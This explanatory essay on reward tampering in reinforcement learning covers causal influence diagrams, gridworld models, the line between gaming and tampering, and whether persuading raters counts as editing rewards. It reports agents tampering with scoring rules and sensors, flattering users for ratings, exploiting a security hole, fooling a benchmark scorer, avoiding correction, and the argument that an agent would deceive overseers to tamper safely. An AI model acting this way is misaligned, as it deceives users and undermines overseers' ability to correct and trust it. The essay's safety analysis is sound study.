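# Direct and indirect influence of an AI agent on its own reward

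## How an agent gets its reward, and how a causal diagram shows what it may want to influence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score, called its reward. The reward is a proxy for how well the agent does the task its designers care about. An agent can raise its reward by doing the task, but sometimes also by influencing the people who judge its work or by altering the system that produces the reward. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the last two methods differ in principle.

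Suppose a user asks an AI assistant why the totals in her spreadsheet are wrong. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if she gives it a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. It could get a thumbs-up by finding and correcting the faulty formula. It could also miss the fault but get a thumbs-up anyway by praising her careful work and confidently telling her that the totals are right. Or, if it has access to the company's ratings database, it could change her 0 to a 1. In all three cases, the assistant's *observed reward*, the number it receives, is 1.

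Editing the database is *direct influence*, in which the agent changes the code, data or sensors that compute its reward. Winning the user over with praise is *indirect influence*, which works through ordinary actions that alter what a person sees, believes, feels or wants. Both act on the *reward process*, meaning everything that turns events into observed reward: sensors, code, stored ratings and, where people give feedback, the people. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use *reward tampering* for inappropriate influence by the agent on that process. They cite a hypothesis of the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes". If Russell is right, they write, and the intended task is to serve useful content, then present-day algorithms already tamper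 with their reward process. The definition needs the word "inappropriate", since the user with the repaired spreadsheet also presses the button because of what she sees and feels, and nobody would call the repair tampering.

### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's temperature, and the *actions* are turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the agent learns that heating a cold room earns reward, and its policy becomes sensible.

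Researchers usually treat such problems as a *Markov decision process*. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's goal is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

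Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Together, $T$ and $\gamma$ set the *optimisation horizon*, which is how many future steps of reward the training objective counts. A long horizon gives the agent a reason to change the state, which may include people, now in order to get reward later.

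The framework also assumes that the designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and track the intended reward separately from the observed one. For the thermostat, the two differ if the heater stands right beside the sensor, because a reading of 70°F earns a reward of 1 while the rest of the room stays cold.

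### Reward from human judgement

No one can write down a formula for what makes an answer to an arbitrary question good, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement instead. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They sample two or more answers to the same prompt and show them to *raters*, the people whose feedback serves as reward or as training data for it. The raters pick the best of these answers, which may still be incorrect.

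Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts how raters would score new outputs. The usual version, Lambert explains, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

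If two answers have equal scores, raters are expected to prefer each one half the time. They are expected to prefer an answer that leads by one point about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all comparisons.

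The policy comes last. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well. A penalty holds it near its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimized too strongly for its scores starts to produce text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this method, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training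 sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

In standard RLHF, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, each episode ends after one answer, and that answer doesn't affect the next prompt. So $T$ is usually 1, and the agent has no later state to influence. No rater reads the answers while the policy trains against the reward model, but answers can persuade raters earlier, when they make the comparisons used to train the reward model. If raters preferred flattering answers, the reward model then gives flattery a high score.

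An agent trained on live feedback interacts directly with the people who score it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. They instead used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. They fitted a reward model to a million logged examples to predict the probability of a heart, then trained a language model on it together with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the baseline. Optimizing too strongly for hearts led the model to repeatedly end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". This fits the data, because users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly. The farewell doesn't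 edit any record, but it doesn't help with the user's task either.

Other companies also use users' reactions in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, takes about five hours to turn users' interactions with its Composer model into reward signals, adjust the model's weights, test the result and release it. Users whose reactions train the next version have already used the last one, so the data include any effect it had on their habits or expectations. Everitt and colleagues model only *online* learning, in which the agent learns while in use. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training on logged data, but leave the details open.

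### Drawing the causes

Researchers draw a *causal influence diagram* to find out which parts of such a loop an agent has reason to influence. The diagram is a graph of the agent's decisions, its reward and the variables between them. Square nodes represent decisions, diamonds represent utility, and round *chance nodes* represent everything else. Utility is the quantity that the agent maximises, which here is its observed reward. A solid arrow means that one variable may causally affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a cycle.

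Missing arrows are also informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the program has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link to the recommendation from the step count but none from physical activity, so the recommendation can depend on activity only to the extent that the step count reveals it.

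Suppose a social media app picks a post for a user and earns a reward if she clicks on it. The app can estimate her mood when she arrives, and the post may change that mood.

```
mood before ····> post shown ────────> click
     │                │                  ▲
     │                ▼                  │
     └─────────> mood after ─────────────┘
```

The post is the decision, the click is the utility, and the two moods are chance nodes. The diagram shows only which variables can affect which. A full model also gives each variable except the decision a function that computes its value from a random term and the variables with arrows into it. The policy determines the decision.

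### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the concept that the rest of the analysis needs. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if controlling that variable is a way to change its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the formal version. Let $A$ be the decision, $\mathbf{pa}^A$ the information available when the agent makes it, and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. The agent has the incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some action $a$ for which

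$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_a} \mid \mathbf{pa}^A\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^A\big]$$

$\mathcal{U}_{X_a}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under action $a$, while everything else followed from the action the agent really took. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same test by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in all other ways. The agent has an incentive over $X$ if the first copy can change the utility.

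Some invented numbers show how this works for the app. Suppose that the user arrives calm, that a quiet post leaves her calm, and that an enraging post makes her angry. Her probability of clicking depends on both the post and her mood:

| Post shown | Probability of a click if she is calm | Probability of a click if she is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Enraging | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The best policy shows the enraging post, which makes her angry and gives an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the quiet post. If the app still showed the enraging post but her mood were what the quiet post would have produced, the expected reward would fall to 0.30, because part of the enraging post's reward comes from her anger. Since 0.30 differs from 0.50, the app has an instrumental control incentive over her mood.

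We can find the candidates for such an incentive from the diagram alone, without numbers. *Agent Incentives* shows that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions for the diagram produces the incentive. In the app's diagram, the arrows lead from the post through the later mood to the click, so the diagram admits an incentive over the later mood. No arrow leads from the post back to the mood in which the user arrived, so the app can have no such incentive over that earlier mood, however much it might gain from users who arrive angry. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it.

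The criterion can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. Suppose the table instead gave the enraging post a click probability of 0.30 and the quiet post 0.20, whatever the user's mood. The app would still show the enraging post and she would still get angry, but putting her in the calmer mood would leave the expected reward at 0.30. The agent would therefore have no incentive to influence her mood, even though the diagram is unchanged. Her anger would be a *side effect*, a change that the agent causes without any incentive to cause it. To rule out the incentive from the diagram alone, a modeller would have to delete the arrow from mood to click, and would need grounds for believing that mood does not affect clicks.

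A finding that an agent has no incentive holds only within limits, because the criterion covers one decision by one agent. For an agent that acts many times, a modeller can hold all decisions but one fixed or treat the whole policy as a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues find drawbacks in both. They give the example of actor-critic, a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them and learns to predict the real reward. In the actor's diagram, no path to its score runs through the state of the world, so by the criterion, the actor has no incentive to influence that state. It still behaves as if it had one, because the critic keeps adapting to what really happens. The same problem can arise in RLHF. When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, no path to its score runs through any user's mood, but a developer who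 keeps refitting the reward model to users' reactions restores that connection outside the diagram.

The definition also concerns what optimal policies could gain, whereas intention, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the word, concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An incentive in this sense is not necessarily a fault. Mr Jones has an incentive to influence how green his grass is, and an assistant that earns its thumbs-up by honest work has an incentive to influence whether the spreadsheet's sums are correct.

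## Editing the reward channel

An assistant that changes a 0 to a 1 in the ratings database changes how the user's opinion is recorded without changing the opinion. Everitt and colleagues classify such tampering by which part of the reward process the agent inappropriately influences. An agent can tamper with the *implemented reward function*, which is the rule or program currently used to turn information about the world into a number. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, for example by interfering with the camera or GPS receiver that supplies the information. Similarly, a student who wants a better mark than she deserves could alter the answer key or hand in a classmate's paper under her own name.

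Everitt and colleagues treat changing the scoring program's output the same as changing its source code, so the database edit resembles altering the answer key.

### Electrodes, wireheading and the delusion box

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments on rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. A rat could press a button to produce a rewarding sensation directly, without food or any other normal cause. The rats soon pressed it so persistently that they neglected to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in patients with brain electrodes. Writers on AI, including Nick Bostrom and Roman Yampolskiy, call it *wireheading* when a machine similarly takes control of its reward signal and so no longer needs to do its task to be rewarded.

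The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem while designing an AI system. His Gödel machines, described in 2007, can rewrite any part of their own source code, including the part that scores their behaviour. He proposed that such a machine should evaluate its plans using its current scoring rule, an idea that later designs build on.

In both cases, the agent alters the reward directly. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a different possibility, the *delusion box*, which a highly capable AI builds around itself and its reward function so that it controls all of the function's inputs. The reward function is unchanged, but it gives high rewards for results that would be excellent if they were real. Everitt and colleagues see a mild human version in virtual reality headsets, which people develop partly to trick their own brains into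 responding as if they were somewhere more interesting.

### When the agent can change the rule

Everitt and colleagues write the reward function as $R(S; \Theta^R)$, where $S$ is the state of the world and the parameter $\Theta^R$ fixes which scoring rule applies. The *intended parameter* $\Theta^R_*$ represents the rule that the designers want, and it stays the same throughout. The *implemented parameter* $\Theta^R_t$ represents the rule in use at step $t$, and it can change from one step to the next. Each step therefore has an observed reward $R_t$ and an intended reward $R^*_t$:

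$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_*)$$

A further term gives the probability of each possible rule at the next step:

$$\Pr\big(\Theta^R_{t+1} = \theta \;\big|\; A_t,\ S_t,\ \Theta^R_*,\ \Theta^R_t\big)$$

The next rule depends on the current one, because a rule usually stays in force until someone changes it. It also depends on the intended rule, because a user who notices a mistake will correct the rule towards what she wants. Finally, it depends on the state and the agent's action $A_t$, so the same term covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference.

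Their running example is a *gridworld*, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking towards them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The implemented rule has one setting for diamonds and one for rocks:

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

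Each setting is either +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so at every step the agent should gain a point for each diamond in the goal area and lose one for each rock. At the start the settings are reversed, so the agent gains points for rocks. If the agent visits the square that holds the user, both settings change to their intended values. Two other squares hold the settings, and stepping onto one of them flips the sign of that setting.

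Since neither setting can exceed +1, the reward at any step cannot exceed the number of objects in the goal area. If the goal area contains both kinds of object, the reward equals that number only when both settings are +1. A *standard agent* maximises the sum of its observed rewards, so the optimal standard agent makes both settings +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. It can do so whether or not the user has corrected it. From the starting position, it needs to step once onto the diamond setting, and after a visit to the user, once onto the rock setting.

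Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and one rock. The table shows the most reward it can get per step under three pairs of settings, and the reward for the same result under the intended rule.

| Diamond and rock settings | How they come about | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | Starting position | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| +1 and −1 | The agent visits the user | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
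| +1 and +1 | The agent flips one setting | Both | 2 | 0 |

Tampering doubles the observed reward. It also reduces the intended reward from 1 to 0, because the rock cancels out the diamond. The agent still delivers the diamond, so an observer who checked only for diamonds would find nothing wrong.

Flipping a setting takes time, however. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the setting and deliver the second object, and would otherwise have earned one point per step. Afterwards it earns two points per step instead of one, so it makes up the loss in ten more steps and gains from then on. If the episode ends before it has made up the loss, tampering lowers its total reward. A short optimisation horizon can thus remove the incentive to tamper even if the agent is still able to do so.

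In the causal influence diagram for this kind of problem, the implemented rule is a variable of its own. A simplified version, without the state and rule at the first step, looks like this:

```
intended rule ────> rule at step 2 ────> reward at step 2
                          ▲                     ▲
                          │                     │
                    first action ──────> state at step 2
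```

Two directed paths lead from the first action to the reward. In the path through the state, the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, which earns reward. In the path through the rule, the agent flips a setting so that objects already in the goal area earn more. The second path satisfies the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives, so the diagram admits an incentive for the agent to control the rule. Both paths also extend to rewards at later steps, because diamonds and settings stay as the agent leaves them. The user benefits from where the diamonds are but rarely from the settings, so the designers want the agent to earn reward only through the state.

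Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function, though not if, for example, the function already gives every state the maximum reward. They see no reason in principle why a future system couldn't discover this kind of tampering, since people can easily see how it would raise the reward.

### Conditions that the designer has to supply

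The model so far does not mark the flipped setting as wrong. Visiting the user also changes the rule through the agent's own action, and the diagram represents both changes with the same arrow. To separate them, Everitt and colleagues introduce *intended-RF conditions*, where RF stands for reward function. The user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that these conditions will hold, and hopes that under them the implemented rule will match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically, they require that the agent not tamper with the reward function's source code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Formally, the conditions are a subset of all state-action pairs. In the gridworld, they are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the squares that hold the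 settings.

The condition about walking around the user means that an agent can tamper with a rule by keeping it unchanged. An agent that gets points for rocks could keep getting them by avoiding the person who would correct the rule. AI safety researchers call an agent's willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*. Everitt and colleagues point out that corrigibility overlaps with reward tampering, since preventing an update to the reward function is a form of tampering.

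The condition about feedback extends the definition to reward functions that developers train on people's judgements, since an agent may be able to influence the training. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering* and include it under tampering with the reward function. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

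Because the conditions come from outside the model, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify this kind of tampering in a standard Markov decision process. A small change to the gridworld shows why. Suppose a modeller treats the two settings as part of the state, like the positions of the rocks. The reward is then a fixed function of this larger state, and the best policy is still to step onto the right square and then collect everything. But the model no longer contains a reward function that the agent has altered. Stepping onto the square that flips the setting now appears to be a legitimate move that makes rocks valuable. Both models predict the same behaviour and the same number of points. They differ only in whether the modeller has labelled part of the board as the scoring rule and specified what the agent must not do to it.

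Direct influence may be hard to identify because it doesn't seem to require a special kind of action, such as opening a file. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by performing a specific sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent might use the bug to maximise its score directly. The agent would change the program using only button presses that players make all the time.

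Whether an agent's behavior counts as tampering also depends on what its designers intended. A social media feed that sways users' emotions to collect likes is tampering only if its intended task is to serve useful content. If the company wanted as many likes as possible, by whatever means, the feed would be performing its intended task.

Under this definition, therefore, the assistant that praises a user's faulty spreadsheet may or may not be tampering, depending on what its designers assumed. If they assumed only that the assistant would leave the ratings database alone, the praise breaks no condition and isn't tampering. It does count as tampering if they also assumed that flattery wouldn't influence users' ratings. Designers seldom write such assumptions down, and Everitt and colleagues allow them to be implicit, so there may be no record of what the designers assumed.

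### When the agent can change what the rule receives

Tampering with inputs leaves the reward rule unchanged but gives it false information. In another hypothetical case, a self-driving car earns a reward for reaching its destination. It discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

To model such cases, Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward function has access to the full state. It receives an observation $O_t$ instead, and a new parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation depends on the state:

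$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

The reward is then a function of what the agent has done and observed so far. Some variation in the observation parameter $\Theta^O_t$ is harmless. For example, if the agent and its reward function share a camera, the view changes whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designers intended. The path to look for in the diagram runs from the action to the observation parameter, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

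In the matching gridworld, the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area. One special square adds a fake diamond to the view and another adds a fake rock, and these fakes stay in the same place in the view as the agent moves. An agent that tries to add a fifth fake loses them all. The agent can get the most reward without moving any real diamonds, by visiting the diamond square until all four visible squares show a diamond and then going to the goal area.

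When an agent and its reward function share observations, falsifying them also deprives the agent of accurate information. The agent may need that information to plan its next actions, and this need weakens its incentive to falsify the observations. Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive when the reward function has a separate sensor, since the agent can then falsify the reward function's input and still observe its surroundings accurately.

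The two kinds of tampering also differ in how easily someone could detect them. An implemented reward function takes a string of bits as input, and anyone with access to it can try any input. An engineer could keep a set of test inputs, run them every night and compare the scores. The link between the world and a sensor takes the world itself as input, so to test it the same way, she would have to put diamonds in known places and check the camera's output.

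Defining what counts as a change to this link is harder than it seems. Suppose a robot's reward depends on a camera that watches the goal area, and the robot holds a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. Most people would call this tampering with the input, but the camera still works as well as before and shows whatever is in front of it. The full state of the world now includes the photograph, and the relationship between that state and the image has not changed.

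Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering relative to the *task-relevant features* of the state, which here are the positions of the real diamonds. They describe the relationship between these features and the input, admittedly somewhat loosely, as the effect that intervening on a feature would have on the input. If someone removes a diamond from the goal area, it disappears from the image when there is no photograph, but the image stays the same when the photograph is in place. By this test, the robot has altered the relationship even though the camera is undamaged.

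To apply the test, the designer has to decide which features are relevant to the task, just as the designer has to supply the intended-RF conditions. The designer also has to decide what range of variation is intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no dirt could turn its camera towards a clean wall. Dirt on the floor would then have no effect on the image, just as if the robot had covered the lens. But the robot has to turn its camera to do its work, so whether this turn is tampering depends on how much looking away the designers meant to allow.

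### Gaming a rule without changing it

An agent can also earn unintended reward without altering anything in the reward process. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the agent learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The game awarded points for targets as programmed, and the mistake was using those points to measure racing. Everitt and colleagues call this *gaming* a reward function and exclude it from reward tampering. Broader terms such as *reward hacking* and *specification gaming* cover unintended reward from any cause.

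If an installer put the thermostat's sensor beside the heater, the thermostat is gaming its reward, because it exploits a flaw that was already present. If a robot with the same reward carried the sensor to the heater, it would be tampering with its input, though the room would be just as cold.

Everitt and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this boundary. They first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent gives the reward function a falsified input. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns the whole reward process and the second concerns only the scoring rule. A robot that puts a photograph in front of its camera leaves the scoring rule unchanged and exploits the rule's reliance on the camera, so this looks like gaming if we consider only the rule. But the robot has also changed how the camera's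 image depends on the diamonds, and because the camera is part of the reward process, this is tampering in the wider sense.

Whether misconduct counts as gaming or tampering does not depend on how serious it is. While investigating its own training runs, OpenAI found that an agent assigned to recreate a software package had exploited a security hole in the testing interface to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI's description does not suggest that the agent altered the scoring rule or falsified its input. The rule gave credit for the actual submission without regard to where it came from. By the definitions above, this is gaming, although it involved a security breach that many cases of tampering would not.

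In 2021 Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of the day were mostly not capable of serious tampering. By July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were working together to fool or tamper with the benchmark's automated scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI reports that agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. Access alone does not change the scoring, so it would amount to tampering only if the agents used it to change the scorer or falsify its input. Strictly, the agents were also seeking an evaluation score rather than a training reward.

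## The argument that persuading a rater and editing the reward are the same in principle

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to summarise long technical reports. A rater reads each summary and gives it a score from 0 to 10. A database stores the score, and a program passes it to the assistant as its reward. The developer wants accurate summaries that contain what a reader needs. The table shows ten ways for the assistant to get a higher score, beginning with doing the task better and ending with changing the scoring program.

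| What the assistant does | What changes | Does the score still track the summary's quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a more accurate and complete summary | The summary | Yes |
| Adds headings and short paragraphs to the same text | The summary's appearance | Mostly, though a neat but poor summary may now beat a plain but good one |
| Leaves out findings that are hard to check | What the rater can find fault with | Only for the parts she can check |
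| Adds a note arguing that the missing findings are unimportant | Her belief about what the summary should contain | Yes if the note is right, no if it is wrong |
| Compliments her judgement | Her feelings about the assistant | Less well, because some points now reward the compliment |
| Opens with a joke | Her mood | Less well, and perhaps also for other work she scores that day |
| Teaches her over several weeks to value brevity above completeness | Her standard | Yes by her new standard, no by her old one |
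| Marks difficult reports as suitable for a lenient rater | Who gives the score | Roughly, but scores from different raters are hard to compare |
| Changes a stored 6 to a 9 | The record of her opinion | Not for that summary |
| Edits the program so that it always returns 10 | The scoring rule | Not at all |

Headings and omissions exploit tastes and blind spots the rater already had, so they are closer to gaming than to tampering. The note about the missing findings, the compliment, the joke and the weeks of teaching change the rater herself.

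Entries further down the table do not always damage the score more. If the note correctly explains that the missing findings repeat an earlier chapter, it makes the rater's score more accurate. Changing a stored 6 to a 9 corrupts one score, whereas a rater who has learned to value brevity above completeness will, by the developer's standard, misjudge every later summary. The effect also depends on how the developer collects feedback. If the rater compares two summaries side by side, only the difference between them matters, so a joke that makes her kinder to both does not raise the reward.

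### The four premises

The case for treating persuasion like editing rests on four premises:

1. Where people give feedback, their beliefs, moods and preferences are parameters of the reward process.
2. The agent's outputs can change those parameters.
3. Training favours whatever raises observed reward, by any route.
4. Nothing in the agent's data marks one route as the intended one.

If all four hold, the agent has an incentive to change the rater for the same reason it has one to change the scoring program. Both help determine its reward, and it can affect both.

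Several researchers group persuading a rater with editing the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with, including the human feedback that trains the reward model, the code that runs it and the machine register that holds the final number. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives hardware failure and manipulation of the supervisor as two examples of how the feedback an agent receives can differ from the true feedback.

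The gridworld model of Everitt and colleagues needs little change to cover a rater. Let $H_t$ stand for her beliefs, mood and preferences at step $t$, and put it where the implemented parameter $\Theta^R_t$ used to be:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, H_t), \qquad \Pr\big(H_{t+1} = h \;\big|\; A_t,\ S_t,\ H_t\big)$$

The corresponding diagram has the same shape as the one for an agent that can flip the settings of its reward function:

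```
rater before ────> rater after reading ────> rating
                            ▲                  ▲
                            │                  │
                    assistant's output ────> quality of summary
```

The output can affect the rating along two paths, one through the quality of the summary and the other through the rater. By the graphical criterion, the diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive over the rater's beliefs, mood and preferences. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, reach this result for human feedback in general. They point out that a person must observe the agent's behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can always influence her first. In one of their examples, a rater approves of a credible summary that misses key points.

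The formula for the rater has no counterpart to the gridworld's intended rule, $\Theta^R_*$. To add one, a modeller has to specify the fixed standard that the rater's ratings are supposed to meet.

### Whether a rater measures a standard or sets it

A person who scores summaries may be applying an outside standard or supplying the standard herself. When she checks whether a summary gives the right casualty figure, she is measuring it against the report being summarized, and she can be wrong. When she says whether a summary suits the way she likes to read, the standard is her own preference. A scoring program can only measure, because it applies a standard that somebody else chose.

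When an agent edits a scoring program, the program gives wrong scores, but when it changes the preferences of the person who sets the standard, her new scores are correct by the only standard there is. This difference is the best objection to counting people's preferences as parameters of the reward process. On this view, using the word "parameter" for both obscures the difference between making a measurement inaccurate and changing what someone wants.

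The premise still holds as a causal claim, because the rating depends on the rater's preferences whether or not they can be mistaken, and the diagram requires only that dependence. The objection matters when someone calls the change a corruption of the reward, which assumes there is a standard the new rating departs from.

Kumar and colleagues supply such a standard by definition. In their example of a personal assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to her idealised preferences before any manipulation. Her feedback is treated as a measurement of this satisfaction, and it is corrupt to the extent that it differs from it. An assistant that manipulates her into valuing brevity has therefore corrupted her feedback. But a good writing course might change her standard in the same direction, and the definition distinguishes the two cases only if we already know which preferences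 count as idealised and which influences count as manipulation. This problem arises directly in formal models of changing preferences.

Most raters are partly instruments and partly sources. A user who scores a summary of her own medical records can be wrong about whether it lists all her medicines, but not about whether she wanted the list in plain English, and her single score combines both judgements.

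### How much an output can change a person

The second premise is that outputs can change a rater, but they may not change her much. Kumar and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, recommendation algorithms significantly influenced how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. But most large experiments on political polarisation up to 2020 had found that recommendation algorithms had fairly mild effects, in both directions.

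Small effects can still matter to an agent that only needs a slightly higher score. The agent's optimisation horizon also matters, and differently for different rows of the table. Ward and colleagues note that the incentive exists even when the interaction lasts a single step, because the person reads the output before she judges it. An assistant whose episode ends after one summary can therefore gain from complimenting her, but not from teaching her a new standard over several weeks, because the higher scores would arrive after its horizon.

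### Reinforcement without an aim

The third premise concerns what training does once the agent has found a route to reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a model that earns one reward for solving a problem and another for putting a number in a box as its final answer. If the problems are too hard, the model soon learns to produce confident, boxed, wrong answers. The format reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

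A small calculation shows why the route makes no difference. Suppose the summarising assistant opens with a compliment with probability $p$, and that summaries score 7 on average with a compliment and 6 without. Training adjusts a number $\theta$ that fixes this probability through $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model. The average score $J$ and its slope are

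$$J = 7p + 6(1-p), \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(7-6)$$

If the assistant starts by complimenting the rater in a tenth of its summaries, and each compliment gains one point, the slope is 0.09. It is positive, so training makes compliments more common. The same formula applies to editing the database. An edit that turns a 6 into a 10 gains four points, but if the assistant tries it once in a million summaries, the slope is only about 0.000004. Training then pushes towards compliments more than 20,000 times as strongly as towards edits. The formula has no term for whether the points came from a person or a file. The slope depends only on the size of the gain and how often the agent tries the behaviour, so it is zero for a behaviour the agent never tries.

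Some researchers make the stronger claim that a capable agent trained on reward will deliberately pursue it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a smart, reward-motivated agent would be justified in concluding that it only needs to change the memory location that stores its reward. The paper compares the agent to a grizzly bear that realizes it can simply take the fish. Since people would shut the agent down if they noticed the tampering, the agent would also have reason to deceive them until it could tamper safely.

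The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the assumption behind this claim. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not include any thought about reward.

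Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. Later the robot learns how the button works and considers pressing it itself. It can predict that this would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and that it would then put away less rubbish. Because it now chooses actions based on where the rubbish ends up, it leaves the button alone.

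One response is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

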